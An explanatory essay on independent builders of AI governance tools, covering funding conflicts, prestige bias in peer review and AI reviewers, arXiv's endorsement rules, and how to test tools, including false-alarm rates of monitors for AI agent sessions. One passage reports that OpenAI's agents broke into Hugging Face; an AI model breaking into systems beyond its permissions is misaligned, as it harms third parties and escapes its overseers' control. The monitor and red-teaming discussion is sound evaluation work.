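Promptfoo is one example of this. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Ian Webster was leading an engineering team at the chat service Discord when he found existing security scanners couldn't handle AI products. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, say they founded the company in 2024 to help developers test AI applications. By the time of its sale to OpenAI, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, as had teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. It began as an open-source framework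 and later added a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, published on 9 March 2026, the day the sale was announced. OpenAI did not disclose the price.

OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside businesses. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*, it also promised to keep developing the open-source project. By April, the public code repository carried a notice that Promptfoo was "now part of OpenAI" and remained open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code.

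That licence protects users if OpenAI loses interest or steers the tool in a direction they dislike, because others could continue from the existing code. However, they would have to maintain a project with more than 8,000 recorded changes, and the people who know it best now work for OpenAI.

The sale also gives OpenAI control over a popular tool for testing its own models and those of its competitors. The deal announcements contain no sign that the sale has weakened any test, and outsiders can inspect the open code for bias. But they could easily miss a weak test, especially if its flaw is that it leaves out an attack. A builder who wants to keep a buyer from controlling the tests could transfer the tool to a neutral foundation before selling the company, though that would probably lower the price.

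### Is philanthropic money neutral?

A foundation doesn't usually sell AI products, so unlike a company paying for its own examination, it has no sales to protect by suppressing a bad result. But some foundation money comes from people who became rich through technology companies that now build AI, and more of it soon will.

Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the founders and investors whose giving shapes AI's social impact. The two men supplied all of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Moskovitz's fortune comes mainly from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now develops advanced models. In 2021 he also invested in Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he and his wife, Cari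 Tuna, moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", in Tuna's words. By mid-November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million. The couple can no longer profit from it personally, but a rise in Anthropic's value still gives them more to donate.

Much more money of this kind is coming. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. The Associated Press reported a value of about $1.75 trillion after Anthropic's first day on the stock market in November 2026. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it has a stake in the subject it is reporting on.

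The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for examining AI will increasingly rise and fall with AI share prices. Its example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had received $36.6 million from Coefficient. OpenAI brought Redwood in after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If AI shares crashed, The Next Web says, money for scrutiny would shrink as the case for it grew stronger. A crash might also slow the development of new models, but people would still be using the existing ones.

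Nothing here shows that a donor has changed a finding. Donors are more likely to influence which projects get funded and what builders think they can say. A builder who hopes for a grant from someone who made their money at an AI company might avoid criticising that company. Donors who care about catastrophe can instead tempt builders to make every fault sound like an early sign of disaster.

Donors can also object to what a recipient says in public. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant after finding the recipient's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A donor is entitled to do this, but other recipients will notice and may become more cautious about what they say.

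### What funders and evaluators have done about it

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, defends philanthropy's role by arguing that governments won't move as fast as AI. He said of the AI companies in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

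In October 2026, Coefficient announced a more concrete safeguard. Besides making grants, it invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, will now give the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The charity confirmed the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Because the proceeds go to malaria nets, Coefficient's AI programme doesn't gain if one of these companies does well. Donors who made their money in AI can still give to Coefficient.

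Astralis goes further on donations. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and says no single donor dominates its pooled fund. But it normally accepts no unsolicited requests, so an unknown builder gains little from its strict rule.

Another approach is to limit dependence on any one source. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that once shared staff and offices with Coefficient's predecessor, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. Solo builders can rarely do this because their first grant is often their only income.

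METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. METR was previously open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, according to a post by its founder, Elizabeth Barnes.

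METR can afford the rule because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. By contrast, FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies for consulting so that its donors don't subsidise private businesses, and that it has strict safeguards for its independence. Both policies are defensible, since METR avoids the appearance of a paid verdict and FAR.AI avoids spending charitable money on work that rich companies could easily pay for.

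Refusing money doesn't remove a company's influence if the evaluator still needs access. METR admits this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could leave the project without anyone announcing it and remove their own confidential details. METR says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. If an organisation with tens of millions of dollars feels this pressure, a solo builder who depends on a company's permission will feel it at least as much.

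### Working for nothing

An unpaid builder has no client or grantmaker to lose. The researcher who audited eight benchmarks without pay could report defects in a popular one without risking a contract. But unpaid builders still need an income, and their employer may have an interest in the result. They might also judge an AI company leniently if they hope to work there, or exaggerate a small fault to get attention. Tools that depend on spare time also tend to go unmaintained, so even honest results become outdated.

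A builder with no money can still disclose interests as well as METR does. Besides grants, a useful disclosure would list free credits, shares, consulting work, the builder's day job, and any application for work at a company the tool examines.

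## How is work judged when no institution stands behind it?

A builder whose funding raises no concerns still has to persuade strangers that the work is good. Most readers can't check a governance tool themselves, and those who can rarely have time, so they look at who made it.

Looking for an institution behind a tool is sensible. A university or large company has already picked its staff from many applicants, so part of the checking is done. It can discipline a person who invents results, and it has a reputation to protect. If the tool breaks in two years, someone will probably still be there to answer an email. Looking also takes only seconds, because an email address usually reveals the institution.

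Suppose, for illustration, that half the tools from well-known laboratories are sound, but only one in ten from strangers. A reader spends an hour on each tool and comes away with a good impression of 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. A tool the reader likes then has an 80% chance of being sound if it came from a laboratory, but only a 31% chance if it came from a stranger. If the starting figures are right, the reader is justified in trusting the stranger's tool less, but careful strangers are at a disadvantage because most other strangers' tools are unsound.

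### Costly signals

Unknown authors used to be able to make up for some of this disadvantage with costly signals. A costly signal is evidence of quality that is believable because it is much harder for a poor producer to supply than for a good one. Printing a report on heavy paper doesn't qualify, because the paper costs the same whether the report is good or bad. Economists use the idea of costly signals to explain why employers value a degree beyond what its courses teach, since weak students find a degree harder to get.

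Fluent writing used to suggest that its author understood the subject. Someone who didn't understand audit logs had trouble writing ten clear pages about them, because the confusion showed. Tidy code was a similar sign, since consistent names, good documentation and a full set of tests took skill and patience, and a person who had both had usually thought about the problem too. None of this proved that a tool worked, but it helped readers decide what deserved a closer look.

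Clear prose and tidy code used to be evidence of a good producer because poor producers needed much more effort to make them. AI models now produce both in minutes for anyone who asks, which saves good producers some effort but saves poor ones far more. proofbundle's 2,017 automated tests would once have been good evidence of months of work. They are now little evidence of it, because an AI agent can write hundreds of tests in an afternoon, although the maintainer may well have spent months on them.

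In the made-up example, suppose AI help raises the share of unsound tools that make a good impression from 20% to 60%. The chance that a tool the reader likes is sound falls from 80% to 57% for the laboratories, and from 31% to 13% for the strangers. Readers have good reason to rely even more on the institution, because their own quick reading has become less useful. Bad writing still counts against a builder, so everyone has to produce polished writing even though it no longer does much to improve readers' opinion of the work.

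Some evidence is still hard to fake, such as three years of public exchanges with real users. The researcher who audited the benchmarks gave their authors a right of reply, inviting the people with the most to lose to find a mistake. The maintainer of proofbundle disclosed the tool's bugs. This kind of openness would be riskier for a careless builder, but a reader still has to know enough to recognize its value.

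### Do reviewers favour well-known authors?

The best evidence on how prestige affects judgment comes from academic peer review, where experts assess work from famous and obscure people side by side. Reviewers know who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

Two well-known experiments suggest that reviewers who can see names favour famous authors or top institutions. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared single-blind with double-blind review, and Huber and colleagues (2022) compared a prominent author with a little-known one. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which authors from top-ranked institutions had a lower acceptance rate when reviewers couldn't see who they were.

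These experiments show that hiding names matters, but names often leak out anyway. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studies what happens when they do at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. ICLR uses double-blind review and later publishes the reviews of every paper, including the rejected ones. Reviewers first score each paper. If the scores don't settle whether to accept it, a senior researcher called an area chair decides.

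The study covers 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025 and identifies 10,416 as borderline, meaning their scores were closest to the point where a paper had an even chance of acceptance. It then compares papers that had at least one author from a top-25 computer science institution with papers that had none, but only from 2021 onwards, because earlier records don't show affiliations.

Among papers with the same scores, chairs accepted those without a top-25 author slightly less often. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 before adjusting for scores. Reviewers gave the two groups very similar scores, so the gap at equal scores arose after the reviews were in. In some years the raw difference was much larger. In 2021, chairs accepted 55.7% of borderline papers with a top-25 author and 45.2% of the rest.

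Nearly all of the gap came from papers whose authors a chair could have identified. ICLR allows researchers to post a preprint, a version of the paper that hasn't yet been peer reviewed, under their own names on the website arXiv, and many do. The gap at equal scores was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint online before the decision and 0.2 among the others.

This doesn't prove that the names caused the gap. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ in ways the data don't capture. The chair also may not have seen the preprint.

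The gap is probably real, but its existence and size are also less certain than these figures suggest. As a stricter check, the researchers shuffled the prestige labels at random within each year, and in the 2019–2025 data the shuffled labels often produced gaps as large as the real one. The gap in those years also nearly disappeared when they drew the line at the top 10 institutions instead of the top 25. The result was firmer for ICLR 2026, which they had planned to use as a fresh test before collecting any of its data. Across 5,486 borderline papers the gap was 2.8 points, and shuffling produced one that large only about 3% of the time.

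### What the null result means

A lower acceptance rate at equal scores isn't necessarily unfair, because a chair also reads the paper and the authors' replies and may notice strengths or faults that the scores don't reflect. Ibrahim and colleagues looked at what happened to the papers afterwards. If chairs hold less prestigious authors to a higher standard, the papers they accept from these authors should turn out better than other accepted papers with the same scores. The papers they reject from these authors should also do better elsewhere than other rejected papers.

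The researchers tracked citations, two measures of novelty and a measure of how far a paper displaces earlier work. For rejected papers, they also recorded the standing of the journal or conference that eventually published them. Their 27 comparisons covered country, gender and prestige. None showed a group that chairs both held to a higher standard and accepted less often. Papers without a top-25 author later received somewhat fewer citations, whether ICLR had accepted or rejected them.

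This doesn't rule out bias by the chairs, partly because citations depend on attention as well as quality. Famous laboratories have larger audiences, so their papers may collect more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere. That could hide a higher standard for papers from less famous places.

The other problem is that chairs may be using the institution to guess at quality, as the reader in the made-up example did. If the guess is accurate on average, the weakest papers they accept from each group will do about equally well later, and a test based on later success will show no difference. A strong paper by unknown authors could still have been rejected because of the average record of people like them. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and double-blind review is meant to prevent it whether or not the guess is accurate.

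The null result doesn't show that the chairs were biased either. They may have responded to real differences in quality that the scores missed, and papers with preprints may differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to author names. Ibrahim and colleagues claim only that they found a gap in decisions and no evidence that a higher standard produced it. They also couldn't examine bias at earlier stages, such as in who submits a paper.

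For independent builders, the most important limit of these figures is that the comparison group is broad. Papers with no author from a top-25 institution include work from most of the world's universities and from many companies and government laboratories. People with no institution are probably a small part of this group, so the figures would look much the same whether their own gap was much larger than the reported one or didn't exist.

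Chance probably affects decisions on borderline papers more than prestige does. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that a second review would reverse a large share of these decisions. Still, the evidence on prestige gives an unaffiliated author some reason to submit to a venue that hides authors' names, and to post the preprint only after the decision. The drawback is that for several months few people hear about a tool that needs users.

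### Prestige and AI reviewers

Funders and journals with too much to read will be tempted to have an AI model read submissions first, and some reviewers already use one. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that AI may have substantially modified up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences. They tested whether an AI reviewer also favours prestigious names.

Researchers gave ten recent research articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it act as an editor and then as a reviewer. They submitted each article many times, keeping the text the same but changing the invented authors. The author details drew on 40 names and four real American universities: Harvard, Stanford, and a much less famous public university from the same state as each. In a control condition, the researchers removed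 the author details. They collected 402,500 responses.

When the model could see an author's details, it recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often, a drop equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate. It gave lower quality scores to papers from the less famous universities in the physical, biological and social sciences. Prestige had a smaller effect on rejection, which was mostly not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

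The Howell experiment tested one small, old model, and current models may behave differently. Howell and colleagues mention another audit, of nine models reading machine-learning papers, which also found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions. Neither result covers independent builders directly. Every invented author in the Howell experiment had a university, and a model might rate a paper with no affiliation lower than one with an obscure affiliation, or it might make no difference.

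Removing the names may not be enough. Before the researchers disguised the articles, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who had written six of the ten, probably because earlier versions or news coverage had been in its training data. A funder that uses AI to sort applications could still run a small version of the experiment on its own system by submitting the same application twice, once with a famous university and once with none, and comparing the scores.

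### arXiv's endorsement rule

An independent who writes a paper about a tool will usually want it on arXiv, where computer science researchers look for new work. Volunteer moderators check whether each paper is suitable scholarly work, but arXiv doesn't review papers the way a journal does.

arXiv is receiving far more papers than it used to. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the figures: 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris adds that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators could easily spot people far above it.

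arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions. The one that most concerns newcomers took effect on 21 January 2026. Until then, according to Library Learning Space (2026), a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable academic or research institution. Now a first-time author needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

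arXiv's help page for mathematics, *Math Endorsement*, describes a softer rule for some people. An author may get automatic endorsement by having an institutional email address and claiming ownership of an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. Someone with earlier papers but no institutional address doesn't qualify, and the page advises them to switch to one. This exception may not apply in computer science, where most papers on AI governance tools would go. Some of arXiv's general guidance also describes automatic endorsement as the usual case for people at known institutions, which doesn't fit the January rule and may be out of date.

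The change removed a shortcut that people without an institution never had. They still need a personal endorser, as they did before January, and finding one may now be slightly harder because more newcomers are asking the same endorsers.

An applicant needs only one endorsement. The endorser must have posted several fairly recent papers in the area and should know the applicant or see the paper, but doesn't have to verify the results. arXiv suggests that graduate students ask their thesis adviser. Someone without an adviser can find related papers and write to their authors, though arXiv asks people not to email large numbers of them.

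One endorser asks to see the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review. Another, an astronomer, refuses all requests because he gets so many. An independent builder's best prospect is probably a researcher whose work the tool uses or extends, since that person has a reason to read the draft.

### Other restrictions on arXiv

Since October 2025, arXiv has considered computer science review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Review articles include surveys of existing audit tools, and position papers include arguments for a new logging standard, so an independent with an arXiv endorser could still be unable to post either.

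In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include references to papers that don't exist and notes the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Afterward, arXiv may require the author to get new work through peer review before posting it, typically for three papers. Someone with no colleagues to advise on where and how to publish would find that condition harder to meet.

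The latest restriction, from 1 October, limits each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time (Gault, 2026). It applies equally to professors and unknown programmers, and few people working alone will reach its limits.

### How funders check a stranger

Grantmakers are short of reading time too. When they look into a stranger, they are mostly searching for a signal that is still costly.

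A reference works like an arXiv endorsement, because the referee risks some of their own reputation. It helps only if the grantmaker knows the referee or can check who they are, which favours applicants who already have contacts in the grantmaker's network. A builder with no academic contacts might do better with a reference from a user, such as a court clerk or journalist who relies on the tool and can describe what it got right and wrong.

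A call lets the grantmaker ask why the applicant made a design choice and what they tried before it. An applicant who let an AI write the whole proposal will often struggle to answer. But calls favor confident speakers and people fluent in the grantmaker's language, and they will become less reliable if applicants get answers from an AI during the conversation.

Past work is the strongest evidence an independent can offer, if they have any. A grantmaker who can't judge the work itself can more easily check whether other people use it. Confirming that judges and reporters use Charlotin's database, for example, takes no technical knowledge.

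Public review divides the reviewing among more people, and a comment from one knowledgeable stranger could make up for an applicant's lack of contacts. But little-known projects tend to attract few comments, and a lack of comments may mean either that reviewers found no faults or that nobody looked.

Some funders also restrict AI-written work. NLnet does not fund work that is mostly AI-generated, whatever its quality. This makes sense as protection against large numbers of low-effort proposals, but it also penalises honesty, because it excludes a capable person who used AI and checked the result unless they hide the AI's part.

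### The case for gatekeeping and the case against it

The main argument for these gates is that reviewers' time is scarce and a few people use up too much of it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Fabricated references are also becoming more common. The Next Web cites a study that found them in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. That study appears to cover biomedical papers, not arXiv, but arXiv has the same problem.

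A good gate can help honest strangers too. In the made-up example, ten of 100 tools by strangers are sound. Suppose a gate stops 80% of the unsound tools and 20% of the sound ones, leaving eight sound tools and 18 unsound ones. When AI polish makes quick reading less useful, a reader who likes one of the remaining tools after a quick read can be 37% confident that it's sound, compared with 13% without the gate. The gate therefore helps eight of the ten sound builders get a much better hearing, but it shuts out the other two.

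An endorsement requirement helps readers judge work only if it stops unsound work more often than sound work. An endorser who reads the draft will catch some nonsense, but a careful builder who knows nobody may have as much trouble finding an endorser as a careless one. If the requirement stops sound and unsound work at the same rate, it saves moderators time, but passing it doesn't make an unknown author's work more credible.

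Some critics think arXiv shouldn't judge quality at all. *Is AI killing scientific reform?* (Hahn, 2026) cites evidence that publication decisions are surprisingly poor indicators of scientific quality. Many reformers therefore want researchers to post their work first and let the field criticise it afterwards. arXiv had rejected one of Hahn's own submissions because it "does not contain sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". That is the kind of judgement journals make, and arXiv's moderators usually have less time and subject expertise to make it. But few people volunteer to criticise obscure work after it appears, as the empty comment pages on funding sites suggest.

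Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's monthly limit on submissions because it ties the amount of science that enters the record to the hours volunteers can spare. People who work with AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. The complaint is fair, and arXiv itself calls the rule a stopgap, but a cap on everyone's output treats unknown authors better than a rule based on who they know.

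*Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, makes the most direct complaint about arXiv's endorsement requirement, arguing that it puts some first-time authors at a structural disadvantage. The researcher had proposed a provisional route that would let arXiv staff review such submissions, but says arXiv didn't engage with the proposal. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side of a correspondence, and arXiv may have had good reasons, such as the staff time a new route would take. The proposal would still have addressed the rule's main flaw, which is that a person's contacts decide whether anyone looks at the work. Independents can publish permanently on Zenodo, where the letter is posted, without an endorser, although fewer researchers will come across their papers there.

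Rules on AI-written text are also hard to enforce. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's suspensions but doubted that arXiv could police them at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI changes and users adapt.

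AI involvement is also a poor guide to quality. Ibrahim and colleagues disclose that AI wrote some of the code for their ICLR study and made its prose clearer, but they take responsibility for the design and every number. Avasthi dictated complaints to Claude, had it organise them into a post, and then challenged and revised the draft. A filter for AI style could catch both and miss a careless author who had edited out the obvious signs. arXiv's suspension rule is a better test because it targets things like invented references, which show that the author didn't check the work. A reader with no expertise in AI can apply the same test to a builder's report by looking up a few of its references.

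## How can an independent builder show that a tool works?

Correct references show that a builder was careful, but the tool can still give wrong answers. A respected publisher doesn't guarantee that a tool works either, since governments and international organisations have recommended governance tools containing methods that researchers had already criticised.

### Governance tools that mislead

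In *Risky Analysis* (2023), Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, reviewed AI governance tools, mainly from governments and international bodies. Of the more than 30 items they examined, 18 met their definition of such a tool. They also read research from 2017 to 2023 on measuring fairness in AI and explaining its decisions, then checked whether the 18 tools mentioned, recommended or used any of three measures that this research had found unsuitable.

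Two of these measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's decision, such as how much an applicant's income counted towards a loan refusal. Kaye and Dixon cite research showing that these estimates can mislead, and that a developer can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless.

The other measure is the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines. It compares the share of applicants an employer hires from each group, and treats a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If a firm hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. Kaye and Dixon object that developers took this threshold out of its legal setting and built it into general fairness software. They call this "off-label" use, the term for prescribing a drug for a purpose its regulator hasn't approved.

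Seven of the 18 tools (39%) contained at least one of the three measures. Only one tool appeared to name the four-fifths rule. Others referred to software packages that build on it, such as AI Fairness 360, so an official following the advice might never learn that the rule was involved.

The seven cases differ in seriousness. Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP, while Chile's standard bidding terms only mention LIME as an option. A document from Singapore's central bank suggested SHAP or LIME but warned that they might introduce bias themselves. The review shows how far criticised methods had spread, but doesn't give an error rate for any tool.

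One of the seven was a catalogue of tools run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but 15 entries involved the criticised measures, so even a vetted listing is weak evidence that a tool works.

Kaye later studied tools in use in Canada, Chile and Singapore, according to the Privacy on the Ground podcast episode *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*. The World Privacy Forum reports that Chilean officials using the government's AI bidding template were unsure how to weigh discriminatory effects against ordinary criteria such as price. So a template can contain the right questions and still leave its users unsure how to choose a supplier.

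Direct tests of accuracy seem to be rarer than studies of use. The closest recent example is probably the solo researcher's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

Counts from incident databases can be misleading. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database with the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD separately lists events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. The two can therefore give different totals for the same year without either being wrong. The paper argues that most AI harms go unreported, so even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable minimum. That seems right for totals, but a rising trend could reflect only more press coverage or more active editing.

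Combining databases makes counting even harder. The ai-incidents.eu register opened in October 2026 with 25,824 records from seven collections, including both of these databases. As Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* points out, several records may describe the same event.

### Kinds of proof and their cost

Open code is the easiest evidence for a builder to offer, since publishing it takes little more than some tidying and a licence. Experts can look for faults in it, and anyone can confirm that the program does roughly what its maker claims. But few people read a stranger's code, and those who do may miss a bad method. The documentation for AI Fairness 360 cited the research behind its 80% threshold, and governments recommended the package anyway.

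Reproducible results are somewhat stronger evidence. The builder publishes the test files, software versions and settings, and someone else runs them and gets the same numbers. This shows that the builder didn't invent or miscopy the results, though a flawed method will give the same wrong answer every time. For a small tool, publishing and rerunning the tests takes perhaps a few days of work and some computing time. Tests on a company's hosted model are harder to repeat because the company may change the model in the meantime.

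For software that checks records, a builder can also write a second version and compare their results. Konrad Gruszka, who maintains proofbundle, has done this in Python and Rust. A second version by another developer is better evidence, because one author can repeat the same misunderstanding in both programs.

A planted-fault test checks whether a tool finds what it is supposed to find. Someone inserts known violations into otherwise clean records, runs the tool, and counts how many it catches. Ideally someone other than the builder does this, because the builder will tend to plant faults that the tool was designed to catch. The clean records show how often the tool raises a false alarm.

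Small tests leave a lot of doubt. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 planted violations, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 50 clean sessions could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

Planted-fault tests can take only time if the builder writes the cases, but they can be expensive if specialists have to devise attacks. Aydogan budgeted $25,000 for tampering tests on one tool, or about $2,100 for each kind of attack, though this is an applicant's estimate.

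Comparing a tool with existing ones shows whether it adds anything. A builder with a new scanner for chatbot weaknesses could run it alongside garak, a free scanner, on the same model with the same time limit. A person should then check every reported fault and list the real ones that each scanner found and the other missed. The builder should also try something simple, such as a keyword search, because a complicated tool that does no better isn't worth adopting. The comparison mostly takes computing time and a week or two of work. It's easy to rig by choosing a weak competitor or leaving it on poor settings.

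In an outside security audit, specialists try to break the code. This matters most for tools that sign or store evidence, where one mistake could let forged records pass as real. Aydogan budgeted $40,000 for VAOL's audit and promised to publish the report even if it showed that the code needed a full rewrite. An audit applies to one version, and VAOL had already gone through 29 releases. It also usually covers only security, so a log could pass even if it left out information investigators need.

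Gruszka has found a cheaper partial substitute for the professional review he wants for proofbundle's core code. An independent reviewer attacks proofbundle's set of test cases, and Gruszka fixes the faults in public. This gives a careful reader more evidence than the builder's own tests do.

The strongest evidence is regular use by someone who would be worse off if the tool failed. For example, a bank that relies on a log in a dispute with a customer has reason to check it closely and to stop using it if it's wrong. Getting this evidence takes little money, but the builder often spends years answering questions and fixing problems. A builder can start smaller by asking one organisation to run the tool alongside its existing process for a month and publish the cases where their results differ.

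People's use of a tool is strong evidence that it works only if they would notice a failure and be harmed by it. Agencies that recommended flawed fairness measures met neither condition very well, because the people harmed by a biased system would mostly be members of the public.

### A monitor whose alarms are mostly false

Suppose a monitor reads records of AI agents' sessions and flags possible rule violations. In tests, it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean sessions. The share of its alarms that are real also depends on how common violations are, but many buyers would assume from the test results that it is about nine in ten.

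If one session in 200 contains a violation, then 50 of 10,000 sessions contain one and 9,950 are clean. The monitor catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 199 of the clean sessions, so it raises 244 alarms. Only 45 of them (18%) are real.

In general, if *d* is the share of violations that the monitor catches, *f* is the share of clean sessions that it wrongly flags, and *v* is the share of all sessions that contain a violation, then:

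share of alarms that are real = (*d* × *v*) ÷ (*d* × *v* + *f* × (1 − *v*))

Here that gives 0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.0199), or 0.184. The same monitor gives very different results depending on how common violations are.

| Sessions that contain a violation | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 | 70% |
| 1 in 200 | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2% |

Many planted-fault tests resemble the top row because equal numbers of good and bad cases are convenient. If a builder reports that 98% of alarms were correct in such a test, the figure is accurate for the test but badly misleading for anyone who plans to use the monitor at work.

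Overall accuracy is even less useful. The monitor classifies 9,796 of the 10,000 sessions correctly, or 98%, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.5%.

If the monitor caught every violation, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 18% to 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would instead raise it to 69%. When violations are rare, a builder usually gains more from reducing false alarms, provided the monitor doesn't start missing many more real violations.

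A monitor can still be worth using if 18% of its alarms are real. A reviewer could find 45 of the 50 violations by reading 244 of the 10,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, that would take about 41 hours, or 54 minutes per violation found. But the reviewer might stop taking alarms seriously after a run of false ones. The monitor would also be a poor choice for automatic blocking, since it would block 199 sessions without violations to stop 45 with them.

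It also matters whether the 2% rate applies to each session or each message. If it applied to each message, and errors occurred independently, a clean session of 50 messages would have a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

So a builder should publish:

- the number of violations and clean sessions in the test, and how many of each the monitor flagged
- whether the rates apply to messages, sessions or users
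- where the sessions came from, who decided which ones contained violations, and how often those people disagreed
- the detection rate for each type of violation, because a good average can hide a type that the monitor almost always misses
- the expected share of real alarms at several rates of violation, since the builder often won't know the rate in a customer's system
- the settings and version, and whether the builder adjusted them after seeing the test results

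Once a monitor is in service, customers can use their own reviews to estimate what share of its alarms are real, but missed violations are much harder to count. In the example, the monitor leaves 9,756 sessions unflagged, and only five of them contain a violation. Someone who checked 200 unflagged sessions at random would have a 90% chance of finding no violations. Planted faults are therefore still useful at this stage, because the customer knows exactly how many the monitor should catch.

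The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to grade the severity of harm in each entry of the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that some grades will be wrong, and says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Readers need the experts' agreement rate to judge that comparison, because matching experts who often disagree is a low standard. According to the page, an article is forthcoming.

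### How five projects became relied on, or lapsed

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he wanted AI to have a shared record of failures, as aviation does, to help engineers avoid repeating them. Several people in technology and law already kept their own lists of AI failures, and some became major contributors to the database.

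The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, helped develop and launch the database. McGregor and others then founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it. The collaborative reached full staffing in July 2022 (Schwartz, 2022, *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*), and Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant for maintenance. In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-testing organisation UL Research Institutes, became a partner. The AI Incident Database credits the institute with substantial support and lists four of its engineers among the people who work on the site.

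The database now has more users than its budget can easily support. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports more than 400,000 active users in 2025. Traffic that November was equivalent to nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database, and hosting costs jumped in December. McGregor doubts that philanthropic money suits routine maintenance and is instead seeking sponsors among companies that sell governance and compliance products.

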